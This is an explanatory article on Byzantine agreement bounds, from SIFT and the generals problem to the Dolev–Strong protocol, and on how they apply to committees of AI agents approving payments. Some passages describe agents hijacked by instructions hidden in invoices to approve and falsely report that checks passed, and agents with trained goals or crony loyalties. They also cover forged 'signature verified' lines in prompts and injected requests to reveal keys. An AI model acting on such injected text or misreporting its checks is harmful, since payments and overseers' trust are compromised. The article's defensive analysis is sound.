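# Byzantine agreement thresholds and whether their assumptions hold for populations of AI agents

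## The agreement problem and its terms

Byzantine agreement is a problem in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network. A group of participants must agree on one decision by exchanging messages, even though some of them may behave arbitrarily, including by lying, staying silent, or working together against the rest. Researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, formulated the problem in the 1970s while designing a computer to fly aircraft. The best-known result is that, unless participants can sign their messages, they can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. Some flight-control systems and blockchains now use protocols descended from this work, and since about 2025 researchers have begun to apply it to groups of AI agents. The theorems depend on specific conditions that were chosen with processors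 in mind and may not hold for AI agents.

### A committee of ten agents

Suppose a company has ten AI agents approve or refuse its outgoing payments. Each agent receives the payment request, looks up the invoice and the supplier, and sends its vote to the other nine. It then counts all ten votes and treats the payment as approved if at least six are in favour. The company thinks up to three agents might misbehave, but it does not know which ones.

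If every agent sends the same vote to everybody, all the counts match, but a single bad agent can make them differ. Suppose nine of ten agents work properly and split five to four in favour. The tenth sends "approve" to agent 1 and "refuse" to agent 2. Both count correctly, but agent 1 gets six approvals and books the payment as approved, while agent 2 gets five and books it as refused. If agent 1 then releases the money and agent 2 assigns the same funds to the next request, the company has spent them twice.

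Adding a second round, in which the agents report to one another what they heard in the first, does not by itself solve the problem, because the faulty agent can also lie about other agents' votes. An agent that receives two conflicting reports about a third cannot tell from the reports alone which agent is lying. More rounds help only if the correct agents sufficiently outnumber the faulty ones, and a bare majority is not enough.

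### The exact statement

Each participant is a *node*, which can be a computer, a copy of a database or, in this case, an AI agent. The letter *n* stands for the number of nodes and *f* for the largest number of them that may be faulty, so the committee has n = 10 and f = 3. The designer guesses f in advance; it is not measured during the run. A *correct node* follows the protocol throughout the run. A *Byzantine fault* is arbitrary behaviour by a node, including lies, silence and collusion with other faulty nodes. The tenth agent's fault was *equivocation*, which means telling different nodes different things in the same step.

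Every node starts with an input, here its vote. A node decides when it outputs a value that it can never take back. Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, require three things of a protocol:

- *Agreement*: no two correct nodes decide different values. If agent 1 decides "approve", agent 2 may not decide "refuse".
- *Validity*: if all correct nodes have the same input, they decide that value. If all seven correct agents want to refuse, three faulty ones cannot get the payment approved.
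- *Termination*: every correct node eventually decides. The committee may not leave a request open for ever.

Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to achieve without the third. A committee that refuses everything always agrees and always finishes, but it violates validity whenever all its correct members want to approve. If each agent takes its own vote as the decision, only agreement can fail. A committee that never decides satisfies agreement and validity but violates termination.

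Validity permits either outcome when the seven correct agents split five to two. With only two possible values, the decision is always one that some correct agent started with, but with more values it may not be. If the seven correct agents start with seven different amounts, for example, the rule allows them to settle on an eighth that none of them proposed. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), an experiment with language-model agents, therefore uses a stricter rule, under which the decided number must be one that an honest agent started with. Other protocols impose an outside test, such as whether the payee appears on the supplier list, and call this external validity. In general, validity means that the decided value is allowed given the inputs, and each protocol has to specify which values it allows.

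Computer scientists also sort such requirements into *safety*, which means that nothing wrong is ever decided, and *liveness*, which means that something is eventually decided. Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. A committee violates safety if it records one payment as both approved and refused, and it violates liveness if it never decides. In the second case the supplier has to wait, but the money stays where it was.

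### Flight computers and generals

According to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked the institute in 1973 to build an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of an aircraft. NASA was studying airliners with greatly reduced stability margins, which would save fuel but would depend on computers to stay in the air. The resulting design, SIFT, ran each task on several ordinary minicomputers and voted on the results, typically two out of three. Voting required the processors to keep their clocks within about 50 microseconds of one another, even though clocks drift.

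The traditional way to synchronise three clocks was for each to read the other two and set itself to the median of the three. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978), in *SIFT*, describe how one bad clock defeats this method. Clocks A and B are good, and A's reading is slightly earlier than B's. The faulty clock C appears to A to be slightly earlier than A, and to B to be slightly later than B. A and B each find their own value in the middle, so neither adjusts, and the two drift apart until the system fails. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example when two detectors register a degraded electrical pulse at different moments. The engineers could not put a probability on such a fault, and the reliability they wanted was too high to establish by testing, so they decided to allow for the worst possible behaviour of a failing part, even where it "may seem unrealistically malicious".

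Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) first stated the problem exactly in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Each processor holds a private value, such as a clock reading. Every nonfaulty processor must compute a list with one entry for each processor. All nonfaulty processors must compute the same list, and the entry for each nonfaulty processor must be its true private value. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as it is the same in every nonfaulty processor's list. The paper calls this property interactive consistency. The nonfaulty processors can then apply the same rule to the list, such as taking the median, and will get the same result without having to find out which processors are faulty.

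Until then, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, Lamport recalls in his note on the 1980 paper. He credits Robert Shostak with the four-processor solution and the impossibility result, Marshall Pease with the algorithm for larger groups, and himself with the version that uses signatures. Lamport also wanted the problem to attract attention, and he had noticed how much attention a story about dining philosophers had drawn to a different problem, so he made up a story about generals. The generals were Albanian until his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object, according to Lamport's note on the 1982 paper.

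*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army whose divisions surround a city. Their generals, some of whom are traitors, must agree by messenger on whether to attack. The paper reduces this to a smaller problem in which one commander sends an order to all the other generals, who are called his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

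This one-sender problem is now called *broadcast*, while *agreement* usually means the problem in which every node has an input. Older papers don't always follow this usage, and Dolev and colleagues (1982) use "Byzantine Agreement" for broadcast. The committee faces both problems. It needs broadcast when the accounts system sends out a payment request, because all correct agents should end up with the same request. It needs agreement when the agents vote on that request. If messages arrive within a known time and enough nodes are correct, a solution to one problem yields a solution to the other. If each agent broadcasts its vote, all correct agents will hold the same ten votes and can count them. Conversely, to solve broadcast using agreement, the sender can send its value to everyone, and the nodes can then run agreement on what they received.

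### Messages, waiting and votes

An *authenticated channel* shows the receiver who sent a message. If agent 2 sends "approve" to agent 4 over such a channel, agent 4 knows the vote came from agent 2. But if agent 4 then reports the vote to agent 5, agent 5 can't check that the report is true. A *digital signature* lets the receiver prove a message's origin to others. If agent 2 signs its vote, agent 4 can forward the signed vote and agent 5 can check that it came from agent 2.

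How long agent 4 should wait for a vote depends on the network. In a *synchronous* system, message delay has a known bound. If every vote arrives within thirty seconds, an agent whose vote hasn't arrived by then is faulty. In a *partially synchronous* system, a bound holds only after some unknown time, such as the end of a provider's outage. In an *asynchronous* system, there is no bound, so the other agents can't tell a slow agent from a crashed one.

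A *quorum* is a set of nodes large enough to decide. Seven is a natural size for the committee, because three agents may never answer and waiting for them could block a decision forever. A *certificate* is the collected signed votes of a quorum. For the committee, this is seven signed approvals attached to a payment order, which the bank can check without having followed the vote.

Much of the practical interest in agreement comes from *state machine replication*, in which several nodes run the same deterministic program and process the same commands in the same order. For example, ten copies of a ledger program that start from the same balance and process the same payments in the same order will end with the same balance. Because the program is deterministic, the nodes need to agree only on the order of the commands. An agent that may answer the same question differently on two occasions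 is not deterministic, so it does not fit this scheme without modification.

### AI agents as nodes

An AI agent here is a program built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The program feeds the model messages from other agents, runs a tool such as a ledger query when the model's output calls for one, and sends the model's replies on. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, each agent received a summary of the previous round's proposals, returned a number with a written justification, and then voted on whether to stop. Groups of agents are used to review much more than payments. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) mentions decommissioning copies of a database, altering network security policies and granting emergency privileges.

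A population of such agents differs from a rack of flight computers mainly in how much its members may have in common. They may run on the same model, have the same operator, and read and write the same memory, a store of notes that persists between tasks. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) adds training data, prompts, search sources, tools and the provider's infrastructure. Agents that write to a shared memory lack a protection that the SIFT engineers built into their system. A SIFT processor could read any other processor's memory but could write only to its own, so a faulty one could not corrupt its neighbours' data.

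There are four ways in which a member of the committee can fail:

- It pursues another goal. Training may have left its model with a tendency to get payments through, whatever the invoice shows.
- An outsider has hijacked it, perhaps with a line of text hidden in an invoice that instructs the model to approve and to report that all checks passed.
- It is mistaken. The supplier's name is one letter away from that of a genuine supplier, and the agent misses the difference.
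- It does not answer, because its provider is down or because the surrounding program cannot parse what the model wrote.

The word "Byzantine" covers every departure from the protocol, whatever the motive. Examples include a hijacked agent that sends conflicting messages to different agents, and an agent with its own goal that misreports what others told it. Silence also counts, although a node that only stops has a milder fault, called a crash, which is easier to tolerate. Lamport and colleagues already allowed for hijacking in the form of "a perfectly good processor being operated by a human" intent on disruption.

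A mistaken agent can vote on time, send everyone the same signed vote and follow every other rule of the exchange, so under the theorems it is a correct node with a bad input. He and Yu call such a wrong judgement by a node that follows the protocol an *epistemic fault*. One can instead write "approve only genuine invoices" into the protocol and count every mistaken agent against f. He and Yu grant that this may be a sound, cautious reduction, but it blurs the difference between errors that converge on one wrong answer and errors that scatter and only delay a decision. It also means that one shared error can exceed f. If all ten agents run on one model and it misreads the invoice, the committee has ten faults but can tolerate only three.

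Similarly, a disloyal agent that follows the protocol counts as correct in theorems about Byzantine faults. If it wants a crony's invoice paid and votes "approve" to everyone, it is not faulty, because the definition depends on what a node does in the protocol and not on the motive behind its vote.

### What the theorems take for granted

The guarantees rest on several assumptions, some of which are not part of the theorems. Whether each assumption holds for a population of AI agents is an open question.

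- *Authenticated messages.* Can an agent establish which agent a message came from, and prove it to others, when text from many sources ends up in the same prompt?
- *Timing.* Is there any bound on how long an agent takes to answer, and does the designer know it?
- *Protocol-following.* A correct node carries out the algorithm exactly. Does a language model do so because its prompt asks it to? *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports groups of prompted agents that failed to agree at fault levels where a working algorithm provably exists.
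- *Correct judgement.* No theorem assumes that the correct nodes judge well, but anyone who lets the committee spend money does. What is an agreement worth if the agents share an error?
- *Independent faults.* The theorems hold for colluding nodes too, provided that there are no more than f of them. Independence comes in when the designer has to argue that f is large enough. A *common-mode failure*, in which several nodes fail together from one cause, undermines that argument: five agents on one model all fall for the same forged invoice. A designer can respond by listing *fail-prone sets*, sets of nodes that might all be faulty at once, and would then put those five agents in one set. How should such a list look when nearly everything is shared?
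- *Known membership.* The nodes know who belongs to the group. Copying an agent costs very little, so what prevents one party from entering the committee under six names? Such *Sybil identities*, many identities under the control of one party, turn one dishonest participant into a majority.
- *A fixed set of faulty nodes.* The simplest theorems take the faulty nodes to be the same ones throughout the run. A *mobile adversary* corrupts different nodes over time and can leave nodes it held before. It might hold agents 1 to 3 on Monday and agents 4 to 6 on Tuesday, and never more than three at once. Does the bound survive that, or an instruction that spreads from agent to agent through their messages?

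Designers can also change the terms of the problem. A *trusted component* is a small tamper-resistant part of a node that is assumed never to misbehave, such as a chip that numbers an agent's outgoing votes and never issues the same number twice. If every node has one, a group may need fewer members for the same f. *Accountability* is the property that a broken guarantee leaves proof of which nodes broke the protocol. If the committee issues one certificate for paying an invoice and another for refusing it, the signatures that appear on both prove which agents broke the protocol.

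## Why fewer than a third may be faulty

Without signatures, the committee of ten can tolerate three faulty agents but not four, whatever protocol it uses. Pease and colleagues proved in 1980 that, in a synchronous network with authenticated channels and no signatures, n nodes can reach agreement despite up to f Byzantine faults exactly when n ≥ 3f + 1. A group therefore needs four nodes to tolerate one fault, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three.

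Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. To do so, the receiver needs a known limit on delay and a clock that roughly matches the sender's. A broken line between two nodes looks like a fault in one of them, so the designer has to count it as one of the f faults. The theorem in this form also assumes a direct line between every pair of nodes. Signatures relax the bound, as the next section explains.

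### Three generals, one traitor

The smallest case is a commander with two lieutenants, where one of the three is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. The loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because loyal lieutenants must obey a loyal commander.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order he received. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack, so he retreats. The two loyal lieutenants act differently, which the problem forbids.

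Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be "very suspicious" of this argument, even though its conclusion is correct, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The argument covers only one exchange of reports, so it doesn't rule out that the lieutenants could expose the traitor by questioning each other and the commander for many more rounds. Pease and colleagues had already ruled this out in 1980. They specified every message in three runs of unlimited length and showed that a protocol would have to give contradictory results in them, so no number of rounds is enough.

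### The ring of six

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt found a much shorter proof in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (1986). It starts by assuming that some protocol for three nodes, A, B and C, tolerates one fault. Each node has an input, "refuse" or "approve", and runs a program that always does the same thing given the same input and messages.

Take two copies of each node. Give A0, B0 and C0 the input "refuse", and give A1, B1 and C1 the input "approve". Then wire the six into a ring in this order:

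A0 – B0 – C0 – A1 – B1 – C1 – and back to A0

Each A in the ring is next to one B and one C, each B is next to one A and one C, and each C is next to one A and one B. These are the neighbours each program would have in a group of three, so all six can run unmodified, and none is faulty. Although the protocol was not designed for a ring of six, each program will still send messages and respond to those it receives. We can look at the run from the position of three neighbouring pairs.

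- *B0 and C0.* These two receive exactly what they would receive in an ordinary group of three with a faulty A, if that A sent B the messages of A0 and sent C the messages of A1. In that group both correct nodes want to refuse, so by validity they decide "refuse". B0 and C0 therefore decide "refuse" in the ring.
- *A1 and B1.* Their situation matches a group of three with a faulty C, which sends A the messages of C0 and B the messages of C1. Both correct nodes want to approve, so A1 and B1 decide "approve".
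- *C0 and A1.* Here the matching group has a faulty B, which sends C the messages of B0 and A the messages of B1. The correct nodes have different inputs, so validity permits either decision, but by agreement C0 and A1 must decide the same value.

All three pairs belong to a single run of the ring, in which each node decides once. C0 decides "refuse" and A1 decides "approve", but the two must match, so the assumed protocol cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it covers protocols of any length.

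A faulty node could behave as the proof requires. In the case of B0 and C0, the faulty A can run the programs of the other four ring members, A1, B1, C1 and A0, on its own machine and connect the two ends of that chain to its real neighbours. To do so, A has to imitate a made-up B and C, which it could not do if B and C signed their messages with keys that A does not have.

### From three nodes to three groups

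The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let nine agents tolerate three faulty ones. Three computers could then use it by running three agents each. Each computer would give its own input to its three agents and adopt whatever they decided. If one computer were faulty, at most three of the nine agents would be faulty, which the protocol tolerates. The two correct computers would then reach agreement despite the faulty one, which the ring proof has shown to be impossible.

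This works whenever n is at most 3f, because the nodes then fit into three groups of no more than f. For example, ten agents with four faulty divide into groups of four, three and three. Lamport and colleagues give this argument for broadcast, with each of three Byzantine generals simulating about a third of a larger army.

Three generals, one of them a traitor, cannot reach even approximate agreement, because they could use it to reach exact agreement, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues consider a commander who sends a time of attack. Loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. If the generals could manage this, the commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would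 retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other what he had decided and copy him, or retreat if the other had not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants would always do the same thing, because their times would be at most ten minutes apart, so one could not have 1:10 or earlier while the other had 1:50 or later.

### The oral-messages algorithm

Proving the other half of the theorem requires an algorithm that works whenever n is at least 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues gave one that is simpler to describe than Pease's original. It solves broadcast, so the committee runs it once for each agent's vote. They call it OM, for "oral messages", meaning messages whose content the sender fully controls. OM(f) is the version that handles f traitors.

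In OM(0), the commander sends his order to every lieutenant, and each lieutenant uses the order he receives. If he receives nothing, he uses "retreat". For f of one or more, OM(f) has three steps:

1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other lieutenants. He does this by acting as commander in OM(f − 1).
3. Each lieutenant now has one order directly from the commander and one report from each of the other lieutenants. He follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. A missing message again counts as "retreat".

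With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant sends one report to each of the other two. The table shows what the loyal lieutenants receive in two runs. In the first, the commander orders everyone to attack, and Lieutenant 3, the traitor, misreports the order. In the second, the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2.

| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from the other lieutenants | Decision |
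|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 3 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | attack |

When Lieutenant 3 lies, the other two each have two copies of the true order and one false one. When the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, so they all end up with the same three orders. Lieutenant 2 attacks even though the commander told him to retreat. The lieutenants don't have to obey a disloyal commander, as long as they all act alike. With three generals, each lieutenant would have only one order and one report, and no way to decide between them if they conflicted.

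The proof for larger groups uses the same two cases. If the commander is faulty, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are, so each smaller group the algorithm passes to has one fewer faulty agent. The committee goes from ten agents with three faulty to nine with two, eight with one, and seven with none. Fewer than a third of the agents in each group are faulty. The correct lieutenants therefore agree on what every lieutenant reported, and each takes the majority of the same list.

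If the commander is correct, all three faulty agents may be lieutenants, and the groups shrink while the number of faulty agents stays at three. The algorithm still works because the correct agents have a majority at every level where they count reports: six of nine, five of eight, and finally four of seven. In a committee of nine, only three of six would be correct at the last level, and the faulty agents could force a tie.

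### Messages and rounds

The algorithm requires a very large number of messages. In a committee of ten that allows for three faults, an agent must track reports such as "agent 5 says that agent 2 says that agent 8 says that the sender approved". Lamport and colleagues give the number of messages as up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1), which is the number sent in the last and largest round. The committee sends 9 messages in the first round, 72 in the second, 504 in the third and 3,024 in the fourth, for a total of 3,609 to broadcast one vote and 36,090 to broadcast all ten. The agents can bundle many reports into one message, but they still have to transmit every report. With 31 agents and f = 10, the last round alone would take about two quadrillion messages per vote.

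Later algorithms need far less communication. The algorithm in *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) broadcasts a single yes-or-no value using a number of message bits that grows roughly as nf + f³ log f. Each node counts how many others back a claim and uses two thresholds, f + 1 and 2f + 1, which are four and seven for the committee. If four agents back a claim, at least one of them is correct, so the liars cannot have invented it among themselves. If seven back it, at least four of them are correct and will have told everyone, so every other correct agent will also see at least four backers. The algorithm is slower, however, taking 2f + 3 rounds, or nine for the committee, while OM(3) takes four.

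No protocol can guarantee to finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds, so OM is as fast as possible in the worst case. Fischer and Lynch were the first to prove this, in *A Lower Bound for the Time to Assure Interactive Consistency* (1982). Lamport and Fischer then showed in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols* that milder faults require just as many rounds. According to the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), even if faulty nodes can only crash, every protocol has some run that lasts at least f + 1 rounds, provided that at least two nodes stay correct.

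Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 are faulty and that the committee stops after three rounds. In the first round, agent 1 sends its vote only to agent 2. In the second, agent 2 passes it only to agent 3. In the third, agent 3 passes it only to agent 4, which is correct. Agent 4 now has a vote that the other six correct agents have never seen, and it would need a fourth round to tell them.

This example only explains why simple relaying needs f + 1 rounds. A proof for every protocol starts with a run that must end in "refuse" and turns it, through many small changes, into a run that must end in "approve". Each change leaves some correct node with exactly the same messages, so that node decides the same value as before, and the other correct nodes must agree with it. If every run lasted f rounds or fewer, the whole series could be built this way, and the final run would end in "refuse" even though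 it must end in "approve".

Nodes that make random choices can reach agreement in a constant number of rounds on average. Runs of f + 1 rounds are still possible, but randomness makes them exponentially less likely, as Decentralized Thoughts explains.

### When messages pass through intermediaries

When agents have to pass messages through intermediaries, the layout of the network also limits how many can be faulty. Dolev (1981) proved in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* that agreement is possible exactly when the number of faulty nodes is less than a third of all nodes and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the network into separate parts.

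Menger's theorem implies that if a network's connectivity is at least 2f + 1, any two nodes have at least 2f + 1 paths between them with no intermediary in common. A correct sender can send one copy of its message along each path. At most f of these paths run through a faulty node, so at least f + 1 copies arrive intact. The receiver accepts a value once f + 1 copies from separate paths match.

A faulty intermediary might try to defeat this by forging many copies and attaching a false route to each. In Dolev's scheme, every node that relays a message adds the name of the neighbour it got the message from. Every forged copy then carries the name of at least one faulty node, so f faulty nodes cannot produce more than f copies whose routes are separate. With this precaution, the same two conditions are enough even if the nodes don't know the layout of the network.

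A square of four nodes, with x and y at opposite corners and u and w at the other two, shows what goes wrong below the limit. Four nodes would be enough to tolerate one fault if every pair had a direct line, but here x and y can reach each other only through u and w. If u is faulty, it can alter whatever passes through it so that x and y always end up with different values. x and y cannot tell whether u or w is faulty, and Dolev notes that knowing in advance that it is one of those two would not help them.

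To tolerate three faults, the committee needs seven separate paths between any two agents, so each agent needs a direct link to at least seven of the other nine. If all messages instead pass through one coordinating program, the connectivity is one. The committee then tolerates no faults, however many agents it has, because the coordinator may be faulty and deliver different votes to different agents.

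### Runs with too many traitors

A committee with four faulty agents can still succeed, because the theorem only rules out a protocol that would succeed whatever the four did. Many runs with more faults than the protocol tolerates succeed. Suppose four generals run OM(1), which can handle one traitor, but both the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors. If the two traitors send nothing, Lieutenants 1 and 2 both fall back on "retreat" and agree.

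The traitors can do better by working together. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 3 tells each of them that he received the same order they did. Lieutenant 1 counts two orders to attack and one to retreat, so he attacks, while Lieutenant 2 counts the reverse and retreats.

Neither has any reason to think something is wrong. Lieutenant 1 sees one report that doesn't fit, from Lieutenant 2, just as he would if Lieutenant 2 were the only traitor. Lieutenant 2 suspects Lieutenant 1 for the same reason. Dolev and colleagues point out that this problem is not specific to one algorithm. A protocol with more faulty nodes than it allows for may fail "without alerting any correct process". A thousand payments without a dispute therefore don't prove that the committee has at most three faulty agents, or that it would withstand four that coordinated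 their lies.

A group that stays within the bound can still fail to agree if it runs the wrong protocol. When a committee only counts votes, one lying member can lead the honest members to different decisions.

The bound holds even if faulty nodes coordinate. Lamport and colleagues let the traitors "do anything they wish", which includes agreeing on a joint plan beforehand, and OM(f) works against f traitors who do. The impossibility proof for larger groups even puts all the faulty agents on a single computer, where they can coordinate perfectly. The committee's guarantee is therefore the same whether its three faulty agents have unrelated defects or one attacker controls them all, and independence matters only for the choice of f.

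## Authenticated messages and what a signature proves

The one-third limit depends on a node being able to lie about what another node told it. Signatures make that impossible. Suppose the three generals sign their messages. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he can't persuade Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered a retreat, because he would need a retreat order signed by the commander, who signed only an order to attack. If the commander is the traitor and signs one order of each kind, the lieutenants show each other what they received. They see that he signed conflicting orders, so they know he is the traitor and fall back on "retreat".

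The ring proof no longer works for the same reason. Its faulty node has to imitate other nodes, and it would now need their signatures to do so. A protocol that uses signatures still has to handle a faulty sender that signs two different values, and faulty nodes that withhold a message, pass it to only some of the others, or share their keys with one another.

### The Dolev–Strong protocol

Pease and colleagues knew in 1980 that signatures remove the one-third limit, and Lamport and colleagues published an algorithm with signed messages in 1982. Like OM's, its message count grew exponentially with f. Dolev and Strong reduced the count to roughly n² in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (1982). Computer scientists now call the result the Dolev–Strong protocol and usually date it to the journal article, *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (1983).

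The protocol solves broadcast in a synchronous system, where the nodes can work in rounds:

1. In round 1, the sender signs its value and sends it to every other node.
2. A value counts in round r only if it arrives with the signatures of r different nodes, including the sender.
3. When a value counts for a correct node, the node adds its own signature and sends the value to everyone in the next round. It does this for the first two values only, because two values signed by the sender already prove that the sender is faulty.
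4. After round f + 1, a node for which exactly one value has counted decides that value. Otherwise it uses an agreed default, such as "refuse".

The signature count stops faulty agents from revealing a value to only one correct agent at the last moment. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are faulty and agent 1 is the sender. In round 1, agent 1 sends a signed "approve" to everyone. It also signs "refuse" but shows this only to agents 2 and 3, which add their signatures and hold it back. If they could show it to agent 4 too late for agent 4 to tell the others, agent 4 would have two values and fall back on "refuse", while the other six correct agents would decide "approve". The table shows what happens in a committee that allows for three faults and therefore runs four rounds.

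| Round in which agent 4 receives "refuse" | Signatures required | Signatures the faulty agents can supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | It counts, and agent 4 sends it to everyone in round 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | It counts, and agent 4 sends it to everyone in round 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | It does not count, and agent 4 ignores it |

If agent 4 receives "refuse" in round 2 or 3, all correct agents end up with both values and refuse. If it receives "refuse" in round 4, they all approve. If the protocol stopped after three rounds, the plan would work, because agent 4 would accept "refuse" in the last round.

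The general proof is similar. A correct sender signs only one value, so no other value can count, and every correct node decides the sender's value. If the sender is faulty, a value may count for some correct node in round f or earlier. That node then signs the value and sends it to everyone, with the extra signature that the next round requires. A value that first counts in round f + 1 carries f + 1 signatures. At most f nodes are faulty, so at least one correct node must have signed it earlier and sent it to everyone. A correct node does not pass on a value if it has already passed on two others, but in that case every correct node has at least two values and uses the default.

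This argument doesn't depend on the ratio of correct to faulty nodes, so the protocol works for any f below n. If eight of ten agents are faulty, the other two still settle on the same value after nine rounds, whichever agent is the sender. According to Dolev and Strong, signatures in the protocol show that a value came from the sender and that other nodes relayed it in earlier rounds.

A correct node sends at most two messages to any other, so the committee needs at most 180 messages to broadcast one vote, compared with 3,609 for OM(3). The messages are longer, because each can carry up to four signatures. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), the total amount of data grows with n²f. Dolev and Strong also describe a version in which f + 1 nodes serve as relays and the others send only to them. The committee would need four relays, at least one of which must be correct. This version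 takes one more round, but the number of messages grows only with nf.

Dolev and Strong proved that signatures do not reduce the minimum number of rounds, which remains f + 1 even if nodes can sign every message.

### Why a vote still needs a correct majority

In broadcast, only one node has an input. When every node has its own input, validity requires that if all the correct nodes have the same input, they decide on it. Signatures can't ensure this if half the nodes are faulty.

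Suppose a protocol let ten agents agree even if five of them were faulty. Agents 1 to 5 want to approve a payment, and agents 6 to 10 want to refuse it. All ten follow the protocol and sign their messages. Agents 1 to 5 can't rule out that the other five are faulty and only acting as though they want to refuse. In that case all the correct agents want to approve, so by validity agents 1 to 5 must decide "approve". By the same reasoning, agents 6 to 10 must decide "refuse". But all ten are correct, so their different decisions violate agreement.

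The supposedly faulty agents in this argument sign their own messages with their own keys, and no agent forges anything, so better signatures would not help. A larger share of faulty agents makes agreement harder, so agreement among nodes that each have their own input requires n ≥ 2f + 1.

That number is also sufficient in a synchronous system. Each agent broadcasts its vote using the Dolev–Strong protocol, so all correct agents end up with the same list of votes, and each takes the majority. If the correct agents all cast the same vote, they outvote the faulty ones. With signatures, a committee of ten can therefore tolerate four faults instead of three, and tolerating three faults requires seven agents instead of ten. When message delay has no known bound, the one-third limit applies even with signatures, as the next section explains.

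Random choices can reduce the number of rounds needed in large groups. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* presents protocols for n = 2f + 1 that take an average of 10 rounds if the attacker chooses which nodes to corrupt before the run, and 16 if it can choose them during the run. Dolev–Strong takes f + 1 rounds, so it would be faster with three faults (four rounds) but slower with 50 (51 rounds).

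### Keys in the hands of agents

A node signs a message with its private key, and the others check the signature with the matching public key. The Dolev–Strong proof depends on all nodes knowing one another's public keys before the run, and on each node having its own private key that nobody else can use. Nodes must also pass on signed messages unaltered.

All the agents must have the same list of public keys. Suppose agent 2 gives one public key to agent 4 and a different one to agent 5. A vote signed with the first key counts for agent 4, but when agent 4 passes it on, agent 5 rejects it. A company that starts all ten agents can avoid this by installing the same list in each. Agents from different companies that meet for the first time have no such list. If they tried to agree on one by exchanging messages, they would have to do it without signatures, so the one-third limit would apply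 again. They would also have to settle membership, meaning who may receive an identity.

A company may also run all its agents under one account with a single key. A signature then shows that a vote came from the company, but not which agent cast it. Dolev–Strong doesn't work with such signatures. If the agents' software counts distinct keys, no value can have more than one signature, so the agents accept none after round 1. If it counts the names written next to the signatures, one hijacked agent can sign under all ten names. The designer has to treat agents that share a key as one node with one vote. If four of the ten agents share a key and the other six have their own, the committee has seven nodes and can tolerate three faulty ones.

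Giving each agent its own key doesn't help much if one program holds all the keys. Multi-agent systems often have an orchestrator, a program that starts the agents and carries messages between them. If the orchestrator also signs for the agents, anyone who takes it over can sign both "approve" and "refuse" in every agent's name. A private key doesn't belong in a model's prompt either, because an instruction hidden in an invoice the model reads might get it to reveal the key. It is safer for ordinary code outside the model to hold the key and sign the model's vote.

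Under the theorem, an agent counts as faulty if an attacker has copied its key, even if the agent still follows the protocol. If an attacker controls two of ten agents and has copied the keys of three others, five agents are faulty, one more than a signed vote among ten can tolerate.

Language models are especially likely to break the last condition, unaltered relaying, because they readily rephrase what they read. A signature covers an exact sequence of characters and becomes invalid if any of them changes. Suppose agent 2 signs "approve, invoice 4471", and agent 4 tells agent 5 that "agent 2 was happy with the invoice". Agent 4 can sign this summary, but its signature only proves that agent 4 wrote it, so agent 5 is in the same position as a lieutenant with an unsigned report. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, each agent worked from a summary of the previous round, which is enough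 for a discussion but not for Dolev–Strong. Agents can still write summaries for one another as long as their programs also pass on the signed originals.

The signed text also has to identify the decision it belongs to. A signed message containing only the word "approve" can be attached to any later payment, and the signature will still be valid. To prevent this, each vote should include the request number and the round.

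A verified message loses the protection of its signature once it enters a model's prompt. The receiving program may have verified that a text came from agent 3, but the text can contain a line such as "agent 7, signature verified: approve". The model receives both the program's labels and agent 3's forged line as text, so it may count a vote that agent 7 never cast. The program can avoid this by checking signatures and counting votes in ordinary code, and giving the model only the invoice to judge.

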